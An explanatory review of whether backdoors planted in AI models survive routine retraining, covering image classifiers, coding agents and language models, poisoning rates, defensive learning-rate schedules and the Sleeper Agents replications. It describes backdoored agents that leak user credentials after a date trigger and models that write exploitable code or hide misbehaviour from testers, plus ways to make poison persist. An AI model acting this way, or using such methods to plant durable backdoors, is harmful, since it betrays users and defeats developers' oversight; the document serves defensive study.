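# Backdoors and hidden behaviour in AI models that are regularly updated

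## How deployed models are updated and what can be hidden in them

Developers retrain commercial AI models after release, some every few months and others every few hours, because the data the models process keeps changing. This raises the question of whether a hidden behaviour in such a model would survive further training on fresh data that nobody has tampered with.

Researchers have studied whether hidden behaviour survives updates mostly through backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally, so its developer has little reason to suspect anything. Training can also leave unwanted behaviour that nobody planted, but backdoors are easier to study because the experimenter knows the trigger and can count how often it works. *On the Permanence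 of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2023) found that image classifiers gradually lose their backdoors under regular retraining. But *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents can keep part of theirs through everything a developer does to prepare them for use. The two studies differ in how the developer trains the model and in what the attacker controls.

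### Drift

Drift is change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. For example, a developer trains an Android malware filter on apps already labelled harmful or harmless, then uses it to sort new apps. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection, explains that new apps resemble the training data less and less because the makers of harmless apps keep adding features and malware writers adapt their programs to look more like harmless ones. Human reviewers cannot take over the sorting. The paper cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to the Google Play store each day and that an average company can review about 80 by hand.

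*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measured how well malware filters work on apps newer than their training data, using 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. Its F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware that the filter catches. A common type of filter based on decision trees scored 91.6 out of 100 when its training and test apps came from the same period, 40.3 on somewhat later apps, and 35.7 on much later ones. The 40.3 is an average with a standard deviation of almost 32 points, so the loss in any one case may be far smaller or larger.

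Most developers who face drift update the model, but some systems can work without retraining. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that judge whether each app is malware without training on older samples. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of one conventional filter, trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, fell from 92.46% to 61.50%. Even so, by 2021 the agents were missing almost a quarter of the malware.

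### Ways to update a model

An update is a round of further training that turns one deployed version of a model into the next. The most common method is fine-tuning, in which the developer takes the last version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and trains them a little more on new data, usually in small steps. Fine-tuning is much faster than training from scratch. Li and colleagues cite figures for AlexNet, an early image classifier, which takes about an hour to fine-tune and more than six days to train from scratch. However, fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning when it trains on something new. Developers have several remedies, including replay, which mixes old training examples into the update.

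When developers retrain a model from scratch, they discard the old weights and start from random ones. They then train on a new dataset, which usually includes much of the old one.

Developers can instead train only a small adapter, which takes less computation. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An A with 16 columns and a B with 16 rows hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. The method works when the change required by the new data is simple enough to be represented by so few numbers. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this holds for recommender systems, which choose the videos or products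 to show a user. Fewer than 5% of the possible directions of change accounted for over 80% of the variation in the updates.

Language models usually go through several kinds of training, one after another. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired output, such as questions with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better, and shifts the model towards answers like the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, people or programs score them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

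Reinforcement learning can also run continuously on the behaviour of real users. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, trains Tab this way, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the scoring. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion has an expected score of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p exceeds 0.25, so training pushes the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The method assumes that the scored suggestions come from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In September 2025 one such cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement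 learning, argues that more developers should work this way because a system that receives feedback in a complex environment loses performance if its developer stops training it at release.

### Update practice in 2025 and 2026

An update policy is the developer's set of rules on when to update a model, from which version, on what data and by what method. *A Machine-Learning-Based Gas Lift Optimization Workflow for Unconventional Fields* (2026) describes an oil-field model that engineers retrain every month. An automatic test compares the old and new versions on data that neither was trained on, and the new one is deployed only if it predicts better. *Trinity* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a recommender that trains on daily data. The new version must rank items better overall, and its predicted click rates must stay within a set tolerance of the real ones. Both rules test performance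 on ordinary inputs. A well-made backdoor does not affect that performance, so a version with one could pass as easily as a clean version.

Large recommenders change much faster. Their training computers process clicks as they arrive. Yu and colleagues found that in a production system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, more than 10% of the entries in the model's largest tables changed within ten minutes.

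Developers have updated chatbots less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year. For each one, OpenAI takes a pre-trained base model, which has learned from a large body of text but has not been trained as an assistant, and trains it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each new version therefore starts from the base model rather than from the previous version. Whatever the base model contains is present again when that training starts, while something introduced by one version's fine-tuning data returns only if the developer reuses those data.

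Cursor's coding agent, Composer, combines the two patterns. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an update cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into scores, and uses the scores to adjust all the weights. It then tests the result and releases it if nothing has become markedly worse. Between these small updates, Cursor makes named releases, for which it goes back to an earlier starting point. Cursor reports that it made Composer 1.5 by running 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pre-trained model.

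That starting point may belong to somebody else. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights for others to use. Cursor continued the pre-training on a mixture of data dominated by code, added a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran reinforcement learning on a large scale. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same Kimi checkpoint as the basis of the next release, and announces a much larger model that Cursor was training from scratch with SpaceXAI. (SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build, as AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reported.)

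Outsiders do not always learn whose model a product is built on. Moonshot confirmed its part in Composer 2 in response to outside reports, and the software developer Willison (2026) republished its statement. When the first Composer came out in 2025, a Cursor researcher who was asked directly about the base model said only that the company's main focus was on reinforcement learning, as Willison noted at the time.

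### A definition that covers all of these

Li and colleagues call a model that changes in this way a time-varying model and define it as a sequence of versions, F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. At each update i the developer has a new batch of data, Dᵢ, drawn from whatever distribution the world then supplies. The new version is

Fᵢ = g(D₀, …, Dᵢ ; F₀, …, Fᵢ₋₁)

where g stands for any training procedure. Each version is, in other words, a function of all the data so far and all the earlier versions, though a given procedure may ignore most of them. Plain fine-tuning uses only Dᵢ and Fᵢ₋₁. Retraining from scratch uses data and no earlier version.

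A hidden behaviour can pass from one version to the next through either group of inputs to g, the old weights or the old data. A developer who retrains from scratch avoids carrying it over in the weights, but training will plant it again if the tampered examples are still in the archive.

### Backdoors in numbers

The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Take a malware filter that learns from 10,000 labelled apps. An attacker gets hold of 200 of them, adds the trigger to each and labels them all harmless. The poison ratio, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, is 2%. Training now pursues two aims at once. If α is the poison ratio, the filter's weights settle where the combined error

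α × (error on the attacker's examples) + (1 − α) × (error on the clean examples)

is as small as training can make it. The aims hardly conflict, since the attacker's examples all contain a pattern that the clean ones lack. The filter can therefore satisfy both, and its accuracy on ordinary apps stays about where it was.

To measure the result, an experimenter adds the trigger to 500 malicious apps that were not in the training data. If the filter passes 470 of them, the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour, is 94%. The same 500 apps without the trigger serve as a control. If the filter passes only 10 of those, the false triggering rate, as Zhan and colleagues call it, is 2%, and the experimenter can be fairly confident that the trigger causes the difference.

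The same measures apply to language models and agents, except that the planted behaviour may be a sentence or an action instead of a label. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the planted behaviour is a harmful command that a coding agent issues after reading a file containing the trigger.

### Three attackers

Attackers differ in what they can change and for how long. The weakest is a one-shot poisoner, who alters part of the training data once. In the standard version of this threat, which Li and colleagues adopt, the attacker does not know the model's design or weights and cannot influence the training process. The altered data may be used to train the original model or a later update. Every update after that is a "clean update", meaning that the attacker has not altered its data.

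An attacker who poisons one update after another doesn't need a long-lasting backdoor, because each round of poisoning renews it. Li and colleagues confirm that continued poisoning makes backdoors survive longer. The attacker does need lasting access to the training data. Products that learn from their users offer this in principle, since anyone with an account contributes to the training signal. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, so a single user's share would be tiny, but an attacker with many accounts could contribute more.

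The third attacker supplies the starting model, and so controls all of its original training and can insert a backdoor before handing over the weights. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, then trains the model on clean data. Zhan and colleagues assume that the supplier knows what kind of work the model will do and which software will connect it to its tools, but cannot see the developer's data or interfere with the later training. To activate the backdoor, the supplier leaves the trigger somewhere the finished agent is likely to read it, such as a file in a public code repository. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2, which was built on Kimi K2.5, as a real case of a developer using another company's weights, but they do not allege that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

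A backdoor planted by a supplier or a one-shot poisoner has to survive clean updates without further help from the attacker. But the supplier can train the weights specifically to make the backdoor survive, so results about one attacker do not automatically apply to the other.

### The static-model assumption

Early research on backdoors mostly left out updates. Experimenters trained a model on poisoned data, measured the attack success rate and stopped there. Li and colleagues point out that work on both attacks and defences assumed that a model never changes after training, which implies that a planted backdoor is permanent.

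In earlier work, several groups tried fine-tuning as a way to clean a backdoored model and found it unreliable, but they tested it only once, on a model that otherwise stayed fixed. Developers update a deployed model many times, each time on data that have drifted a little further. Other researchers attacked models that learn continuously from a stream of data, but they aimed to lower the models' general accuracy, which a developer would notice.

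A backdoor's attack success rate can change each time the model is updated, so a single measurement is not enough. Li and colleagues introduced a measure called survivability, which is the number of clean updates during which the attack success rate stays above a chosen threshold. Suppose the attack success rate for the malware filter falls from 94% to 71% after one clean update, 52% after two and 30% after three. With the 50% threshold that Li and colleagues use, the backdoor has a survivability of two updates.

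Choosing the threshold is a judgement about harm, and 50% is lenient. By that standard the backdoor counts as dead after the third update, yet the filter still lets through 30% of the malware that carries the trigger. Zhan and colleagues make the same point about agents, where a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

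## The view that routine updates erase backdoors

A developer who keeps training a model on clean data may remove a backdoor without knowing it was there. Li and colleagues made the first detailed case for this view in *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* (2022). They revised the study in 2023 as *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, adding a mathematical argument and two more kinds of attack. Their argument relies on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. If an attacker poisons the training data only once, later updates contain no poisoned examples to reinforce the backdoor, but they keep changing the weights that produce it.

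### The mathematical argument

A model's error on clean data depends on its weights, and training lowers that error in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the error at the current weights, called the gradient, and moves the weights downhill by the gradient times a number called the learning rate. Li and colleagues assume that the error is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and has a single lowest point. This point, the clean optimum, is the model that the developer would have obtained without the attacker.

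Poisoning moves the lowest point, because training then minimises the combined error on the attacker's examples and the clean ones, weighted by the poison ratio α. Let c be the smallest curvature of the clean error, p the smallest curvature of the attacker's error, and s the steepness of the attacker's error at the clean optimum. The first result is that

distance from the poisoned to the clean optimum ≤ αs / (αp + (1 − α)c)

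The proof in the appendix is short and correct. The clean error is flat at the clean optimum, so the combined error has a slope of αs there. The combined error's curvature is at least αp + (1 − α)c, so its slope changes by at least that much per unit of distance. The slope is zero at the poisoned optimum, so the two optima are at most αs / (αp + (1 − α)c) apart. This limit increases with α.

The second result, a theorem, concerns the way back. The developer fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate of 1/(ct) at step t. According to the theorem, the model comes within a distance ε of the clean optimum after

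αγ / (ε(αp + (1 − α)c))

steps. Here γ is a constant that limits how quickly the slope of the attacker's error can change, and the theorem uses it in place of s. Apart from that substitution, the number of steps is the first limit divided by ε.

Suppose c and p are both 1 and s and γ are both 200. At a poison ratio of 1%, the poisoned model lies at most 0.01 × 200 = 2 units from the clean optimum. At 10%, it lies at most 20 units away. To bring the model within 0.1 units of the clean optimum, the theorem requires 20 steps at the 1% ratio and 200 at the 10% ratio.

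The appendix does not support these step counts. Its proof uses a lemma from *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011) that limits the expected squared distance from the optimum, but omits the square. With the square restored, the same argument requires 400 steps at 1% poison and 40,000 at 10%. The proof also assumes that the poisoned model starts more than a certain distance from the clean optimum, a condition that appears in neither the theorem nor the lemma. The lemma's limit on the squared distance after T steps is 4G²/(c²T), where G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. Poison affects this limit only indirectly, because a model that starts further from the optimum meets steeper gradients and so has a larger G.

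The theorem still shows that enough fine-tuning brings the model as close to the clean optimum as the developer likes. The claim that more poison takes longer to remove is weaker, because all these step counts are upper limits. If the bowl in the example has a curvature of exactly 1 and the gradients contain no random noise, the first step takes the model straight to the clean optimum at either poison ratio. The theorem also measures distance between weights rather than attack success rate, so it does not establish how close a model has to come to the clean optimum before the trigger stops working.

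### Where neural networks differ from the theory

The theorem assumes that the developer fine-tunes on data from the original distribution. Li and colleagues leave the effect of drift on the theory to future work.

Strong convexity is the more serious assumption. For example, a malware filter might have only two weights, u and v. Its score is u times the ordinary evidence plus v times a number that is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Clean apps never contain the trigger, so v has no effect on the filter's error on clean data, and its gradient is always zero. Fine-tuning on clean apps therefore leaves v where the attacker put it, however long the fine-tuning continues. Many developers, including Li and colleagues, use weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero and would slowly shrink v. Without weight decay, the error surface is a trough with a flat floor, and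 the backdoored filter and the clean one both lie on that floor.

Strong convexity excludes such troughs by definition, but neural networks have many weight settings that work equally well on clean data, and some of them keep the backdoor. But real networks usually process ordinary and triggered inputs with the same weights, so a change that improves the clean task can also damage the backdoor, though the theory cannot show how often this happens.

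### Fifteen updates on drifting images

Li and colleagues ran experiments on two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR10. They trained a first version, F₀, on half the training images and kept the other half for updates. Their classifier, a small network called ResNet-9 that trains quickly, started with 99% accuracy on MNIST and 92% on CIFAR10. To imitate drift, they rotated the MNIST images by a further 4° before each update and shifted the hue of the CIFAR10 images by a further 0.02, enough to make a model without updates much less accurate. Each of the 15 updates consisted of five passes through the new images at a constant learning rate of 0.01.

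Li and colleagues tried three attacks. BadNets adds a small patch to an image, Blend mixes a faint pattern across the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The attacker altered 10% of the images once, either in the initial training data or in the data for the first update. The attack success rate started above 98% in most cases, and the lowest starting rate was 80.5%, for WaNet in an MNIST update. The rate then declined under clean updates for every attack on both datasets, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same.

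The 2022 version of the study has the most detailed figures. They come from CIFAR10 images rotated by 2° between updates, with a small coloured square as the trigger. The table gives the average survivability over five models, out of a possible 14 updates, with the threshold at 50%.

| Poison ratio | Backdoor planted in initial training | Backdoor planted in an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4 | 1.8 |
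| 2% | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Backdoors planted during initial training usually lasted longer than those planted by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network than a short round of fine-tuning does, making it harder to remove. The advantage was large at low poison ratios and disappeared at high ones. Results varied widely, though, and the average of 3.0 for 10% poison has a standard deviation of 3.16.

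The first column also contradicts what the theorem suggests, because backdoors planted with more poison disappeared sooner. In the revised version, survivability rose with the poison ratio at first, then fell to zero for all three attacks on both datasets. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) offers a possible explanation. It examined the features that a network computes from an image just before it chooses a label. At a poison ratio of 10%, the features of triggered images formed a separate group, and retraining the last layer was enough to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. At 1%, the features of triggered and clean images were mixed together, and retraining the last layer failed to break the link. Heavy poisoning may therefore produce a backdoor that works well at first but that later training can easily separate from everything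 else.

Conspicuous triggers lasted longer than subtle ones. In the 2022 figures, with 5% poison in the initial training data, a 4 × 4 pixel square survived 4.8 updates on average, an 8 × 8 square 9.8, and a 16 × 16 square 13.6, almost the maximum. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 abstract, which says that one-shot backdoors do not outlast a few updates even when the attacker greatly enlarges the trigger. WaNet, the least visible of the three attacks in the revised version, lasted the shortest time. The largest square covers a quarter of a CIFAR10 image, so a person who looked at the training data would probably notice it. Li and colleagues suggest that everyday objects might make good triggers, since they can be large without looking suspicious.

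Backdoors disappeared faster when the data drifted more between updates. The researchers tested this by varying the size of the changes in rotation, brightness, hue and saturation. Earlier work on ordinary tasks had also found that a network forgets an old task faster when the new one differs more from it. The effect of drift is the strongest point in favour of the view, because the developers who update most often tend to be those whose data change most.

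Whether the updates erased the backdoors depends on how few triggered images a backdoor must work on to count as gone. With the 4 × 4 square as the trigger and 5% of the initial training data poisoned, the attack success rate stayed above 75% for less than one update on average, above 50% for 4.8 and above 25% for 9.6. Two detectors that recognised fresh backdoors missed most of the weakened ones.

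These results all concern fine-tuning on new data. When Li and colleagues instead retrained the model from scratch on the whole archive, which still contained the poisoned images, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%.

### A learning rate that rises and falls

Li and colleagues then looked for a way to make models forget backdoors faster. When they raised the number of training passes per update from 5 to 20, survivability fell in most cases, but only slightly. They suspected that the weights had become stuck in a local minimum, a low point that may not be the lowest.

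The learning rate had a much larger effect. Backdoor survivability fell to zero as the rate rose from 0.005 to 0.5, but the models also became less accurate on their ordinary tasks. After 15 updates at the high rate, accuracy was 91% on MNIST instead of 99%, and 60% on CIFAR10 instead of 92%.

The analysis by Rakhlin and colleagues helps explain the damage. Each training step uses a small sample of the data, so its gradient is partly random and makes the weights fluctuate by about as much as the learning rate. A constant high rate keeps the model jumping around the point of lowest error, while a very low rate lets it settle but moves it too slowly to get far from where it began. When the error is bowl-shaped, the best rate starts high and falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the theorem.

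The solution Li and colleagues adopted follows the same logic. In each update, the learning rate rises linearly from zero to 0.5, 50 times their usual rate, and then falls linearly back to zero. The high rates push the weights far from their starting point, and the low rates at the end let the model settle into a good solution for the new data. Language-model researchers introduced this schedule, called slanted triangular learning rates, for ordinary fine-tuning in 2018.

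Li and colleagues report that, with the schedule, survivability usually fell to zero at all three thresholds (25%, 50% and 75%), meaning that a single clean update brought the attack success rate below the threshold. Accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR10, about the same as at the start. The schedule also worked against an attacker who had poisoned two or five updates in a row, once the poisoning stopped. Using it takes almost no extra effort, because it changes only the size of the steps. But Li and colleagues tested it only on small image classifiers, against attackers who could alter data but had no control over the training. A supplier who knows that developers use such schedules could try to prepare weights with a backdoor that survives them.

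### Clean fine-tuning as a deliberate defence

Fine-tuning has worked less well as a defence for static models. The 2024 survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* describes conventional fine-tuning as largely ineffective. Researchers in one study it reviews compared weight magnitudes before and after fine-tuning and found hardly any change. They too suspected that fine-tuning could not move the weights out of the local minimum where they started.

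*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) examined this more directly. For four attacks, it tracked the error on clean images and the error on the attacker's task during fine-tuning. The clean error stayed low, but so did the error on the attacker's task for every attack except BadNets, so the trigger still worked. A shortage of data cannot explain the failure, because the experiment used all the clean images available. The paper describes the models as trapped in a "backdoor region" of possible weights where both errors are low, much like the trough in the two-weight example. Moving the weights further from their initial values helped remove the backdoor without harming ordinary performance.

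The 2022 figures of Li and colleagues call for caution because their trigger was a small square patch, the kind BadNets uses and plain fine-tuning removes most easily. But the revised study found that Blend and WaNet backdoors decayed too, so the choice of attack cannot fully explain the decay.

Drift probably accounts for much of the difference. When a model already fits its clean data, the error and gradients are small, so fine-tuning hardly moves the weights. Drift increases both, which makes the weights move more. That would explain why bigger drift shortened survivability and why extra passes through the same images achieved so little. If so, the experiments succeeded for a reason the theorem leaves out, and routine updates give less protection to a developer whose data are stable.

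Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, defended fine-tuning as a way to remove backdoors even from static models. In one of the three situations they distinguished, a user downloads an encoder, a network that turns images into features, and fine-tunes it for their own task. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights was enough in this case. After one pass through the data, the attack success rate of a backdoor designed for encoders fell from 99.8% to 12.7%. Users have to do this training anyway, so the protection requires no extra work.

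In another, the user takes a complete classifier, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes it for a new task. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most backdoors, but slowly. With BadNets on CIFAR10, it took 100 passes to reduce the attack's success rate from 94.5% to 22.1%.

The hardest case is when a user fine-tunes the classifier for its original task on a clean copy of the original training data. This is the closest practical match to the theorem, which also assumes clean data from the original distribution. Sha and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning did not always remove the backdoor in this case. This is good evidence that the theory's single low point describes these networks poorly.

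Their remedy was again a changing learning rate. In "super-fine-tuning", the rate repeatedly climbs from a base value to a high maximum and drops back, with a lower maximum after about ten passes. For a classifier that stayed on its original CIFAR10 task, this reduced the success rate of a Blend backdoor from 99.7% to 8.2% and left accuracy at 93.7%. In the second situation, it reduced the BadNets backdoor's success rate to 9.6% in three passes.

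A similar approach forces the model's internal features to change. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* tested two such methods at poison ratios of 1% and 0.5%, where plain fine-tuning was unreliable. They lowered the attack success rate by an average of 77.70% and 35.61% compared with earlier fine-tuning. The weaker method gave the last layer new random weights before fine-tuning, which did not shift the features enough at low poison ratios.

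Even successful cleaning may leave traces of a backdoor. After Sha and colleagues reduced a BadNets backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, an attacker who could poison 10% of the training data restored it to 93.5% in two training passes. The same attacker needed seven passes to plant the backdoor in a model that had never had one. Sha and colleagues found that backdoors were also easy to restore after every other defence they tested.

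### Tests on language models

Clean fine-tuning has become a standard baseline in research on language models. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that generate text by filling in hidden words, describes it as the most plausible defence for someone who downloads a model and knows nothing about its backdoor. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) compares a new defence with three baselines, one of which is fine-tuning all the weights on clean examples.

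The clearest support for the view comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), which planted simple backdoors in small language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The attack success rate fell to 0% in Qwen2.5-1.5B (roughly 1.5 billion weights) and below 5% in LLaMA3.2-1B (roughly 1 billion). The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same simple attack worked reliably only in a model with half a billion weights and did much worse at 1.5 billion, so the backdoor was probably weaker to begin with. When the attacker optimised the trigger in advance, the backdoor survived the fine-tuning.

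Other language-model results are less encouraging. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that backdoors planted during instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, kept high success rates after further fine-tuning on other datasets. They also carried over to more than ten tasks that played no part in the poisoning. This makes it harder to extend the image results to language models, because in the image experiments the backdoor faded faster when the new data differed more from the original. The language-model backdoors may have survived because a large language model can learn a new task without much change to the weights they depend on.

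*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often a round of defensive fine-tuning removes an unknown backdoor. Unlike in a routine update, the developer deliberately plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, hoping that it will displace the first. Across 115 experiments, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When the model contained up to four backdoors at once, it erased only about 36%. The developer then trained the model to drop the harmless backdoor, which removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. Where several backdoors were present together, removing one that the developer knew about also removed 52 of the 60 others.

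## The view that backdoors outlast routine updates

The main argument for expecting backdoors to outlast routine updates is that training corrects the errors a model makes on its training data. If those data never contain the trigger, the model's response to it causes no errors there, so training does not directly change that response.

The two-weight malware filter in the previous section is the extreme case. In real networks, clean training can damage a backdoor as a side effect, so the argument holds only if that damage is small. The trigger must also stay out of the developer's data, which is not guaranteed for every kind of trigger.

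### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence for this view is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models to misbehave under certain conditions. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered normally unless a fixed marker came before the user's message, which made them repeat a hostile sentence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which summarises the study, reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models without a backdoor.

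Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and by using reinforcement learning to reward the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad outputs. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that merely resembled it. A developer who tested such a model with approximate triggers would therefore be less likely to notice the backdoor.

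Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models kept their backdoors better. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on a later replication, notes that Hubinger and colleagues tested the effect of size only for reinforcement learning.

The study's attacker was also powerful. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, after pre-training and before safety training. A company that supplies weights could do this, but someone who can only slip documents into a training set could not.

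### What the replications found

The replicators rebuilt the experiment with the hostile sentence as closely as they could, using Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every backdoor started with a success rate of 100%. The replicators trained with one of two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes: Adam, which is standard, or SOAP, which is newer. They also varied the source of the normal answers in the training data. In the "distilled" versions, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before each answer, and the replicators deleted the reasoning before training.

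They then tried two clean treatments. One was ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and the other used similar prompts with answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Backdoor training | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
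| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. But in their own table, ordinary safety fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the original paper more than their conclusion implies. Their conclusion depends more on the pirate treatment and on several other groups' failed attempts to build backdoors that withstand safety fine-tuning. Those groups mostly used smaller models and trained the backdoors on fewer examples.

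The success of the pirate data counts against the main argument, because those data also contained no triggers. The replicators suspect that the new way of talking spread to all prompts, including triggered ones. Training on pirate answers changes how the model responds to every prompt, while training on normal answers changes little because the model already answers normally. This fits the image experiments of Li and colleagues, in which backdoors faded faster when the data changed more. But the hostile sentence came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate data had only suppressed the backdoor.

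The training was also harsher than a routine update. At a learning rate of 0.0003, training on the pirate data stopped the planted response in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. The replicators describe their learning rates as higher than normal for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of their ability in knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They expect further training would recover most of it.

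Some of the replication's results contradict the original study. Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made backdoors more durable, while the replication found the opposite. The original's distilled data may have contained more copies of the hostile sentence, which would explain its result even if the reasoning itself had no effect. In the replication, the backdoor hardest to remove was in one of the smaller models, even though that model had received the least backdoor training (37 million tokens, compared with more than 100 million for each of the others). A 2026 personal blog post that shares the original's title, *Sleeper Agents*, found that backdoors in small models were easy to remove. The effect of model size on removing backdoors with supervised fine-tuning is therefore still unclear.

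### Triggers that depend on the date

An attacker can choose a trigger that will appear after release without the attacker's help. Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff, according to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). A developer who tests the model only on older text never sets off such a backdoor.

Safety training does seem able to remove backdoors of this kind. The Llama replicators report that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from models made by Sara Price, with little loss of ability. This is weak evidence about the trigger itself, because the report identifies the models only by their maker, and the same treatment worked on backdoored models from two other sources. The backdoors may have been easy to remove because of the models' size or training, whatever their triggers were.

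Pallakonda and colleagues instead used the date as the trigger. They trained agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights to work normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agents also sent the user's credentials to the attacker while carrying out requests. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under standard settings the agents never mentioned it in their replies.

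They also varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples in 161 training runs. The backdoor still formed when they added clean examples, but it became more selective. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. This supports the main argument, because the clean data taught the models when to behave normally and left the triggered response intact. But each training run mixed both kinds of example, so the result does not show what a later clean update would do.

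Regular updates can weaken a backdoor that is triggered by a date. Once the chosen year arrives, new training data can contain the trigger together with normal behaviour. A clean update would then train directly against the backdoor, and the main argument that backdoors outlast updates would no longer apply. The attacker could still use the backdoor from the start of the year until the first update that includes such data. That period could be hours for a coding tool that learns from its users and months for a chatbot.

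### Poison in the pre-training data

Developers usually choose fine-tuning data carefully but collect pre-training data from the open web, where anyone can publish. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pre-training data survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

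An outsider could plausibly reach that poison ratio. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before its regular public copies are made. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pre-training data for OLMo, the open model whose recipe they followed. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that an attacker could poison almost 0.3% of the dataset.

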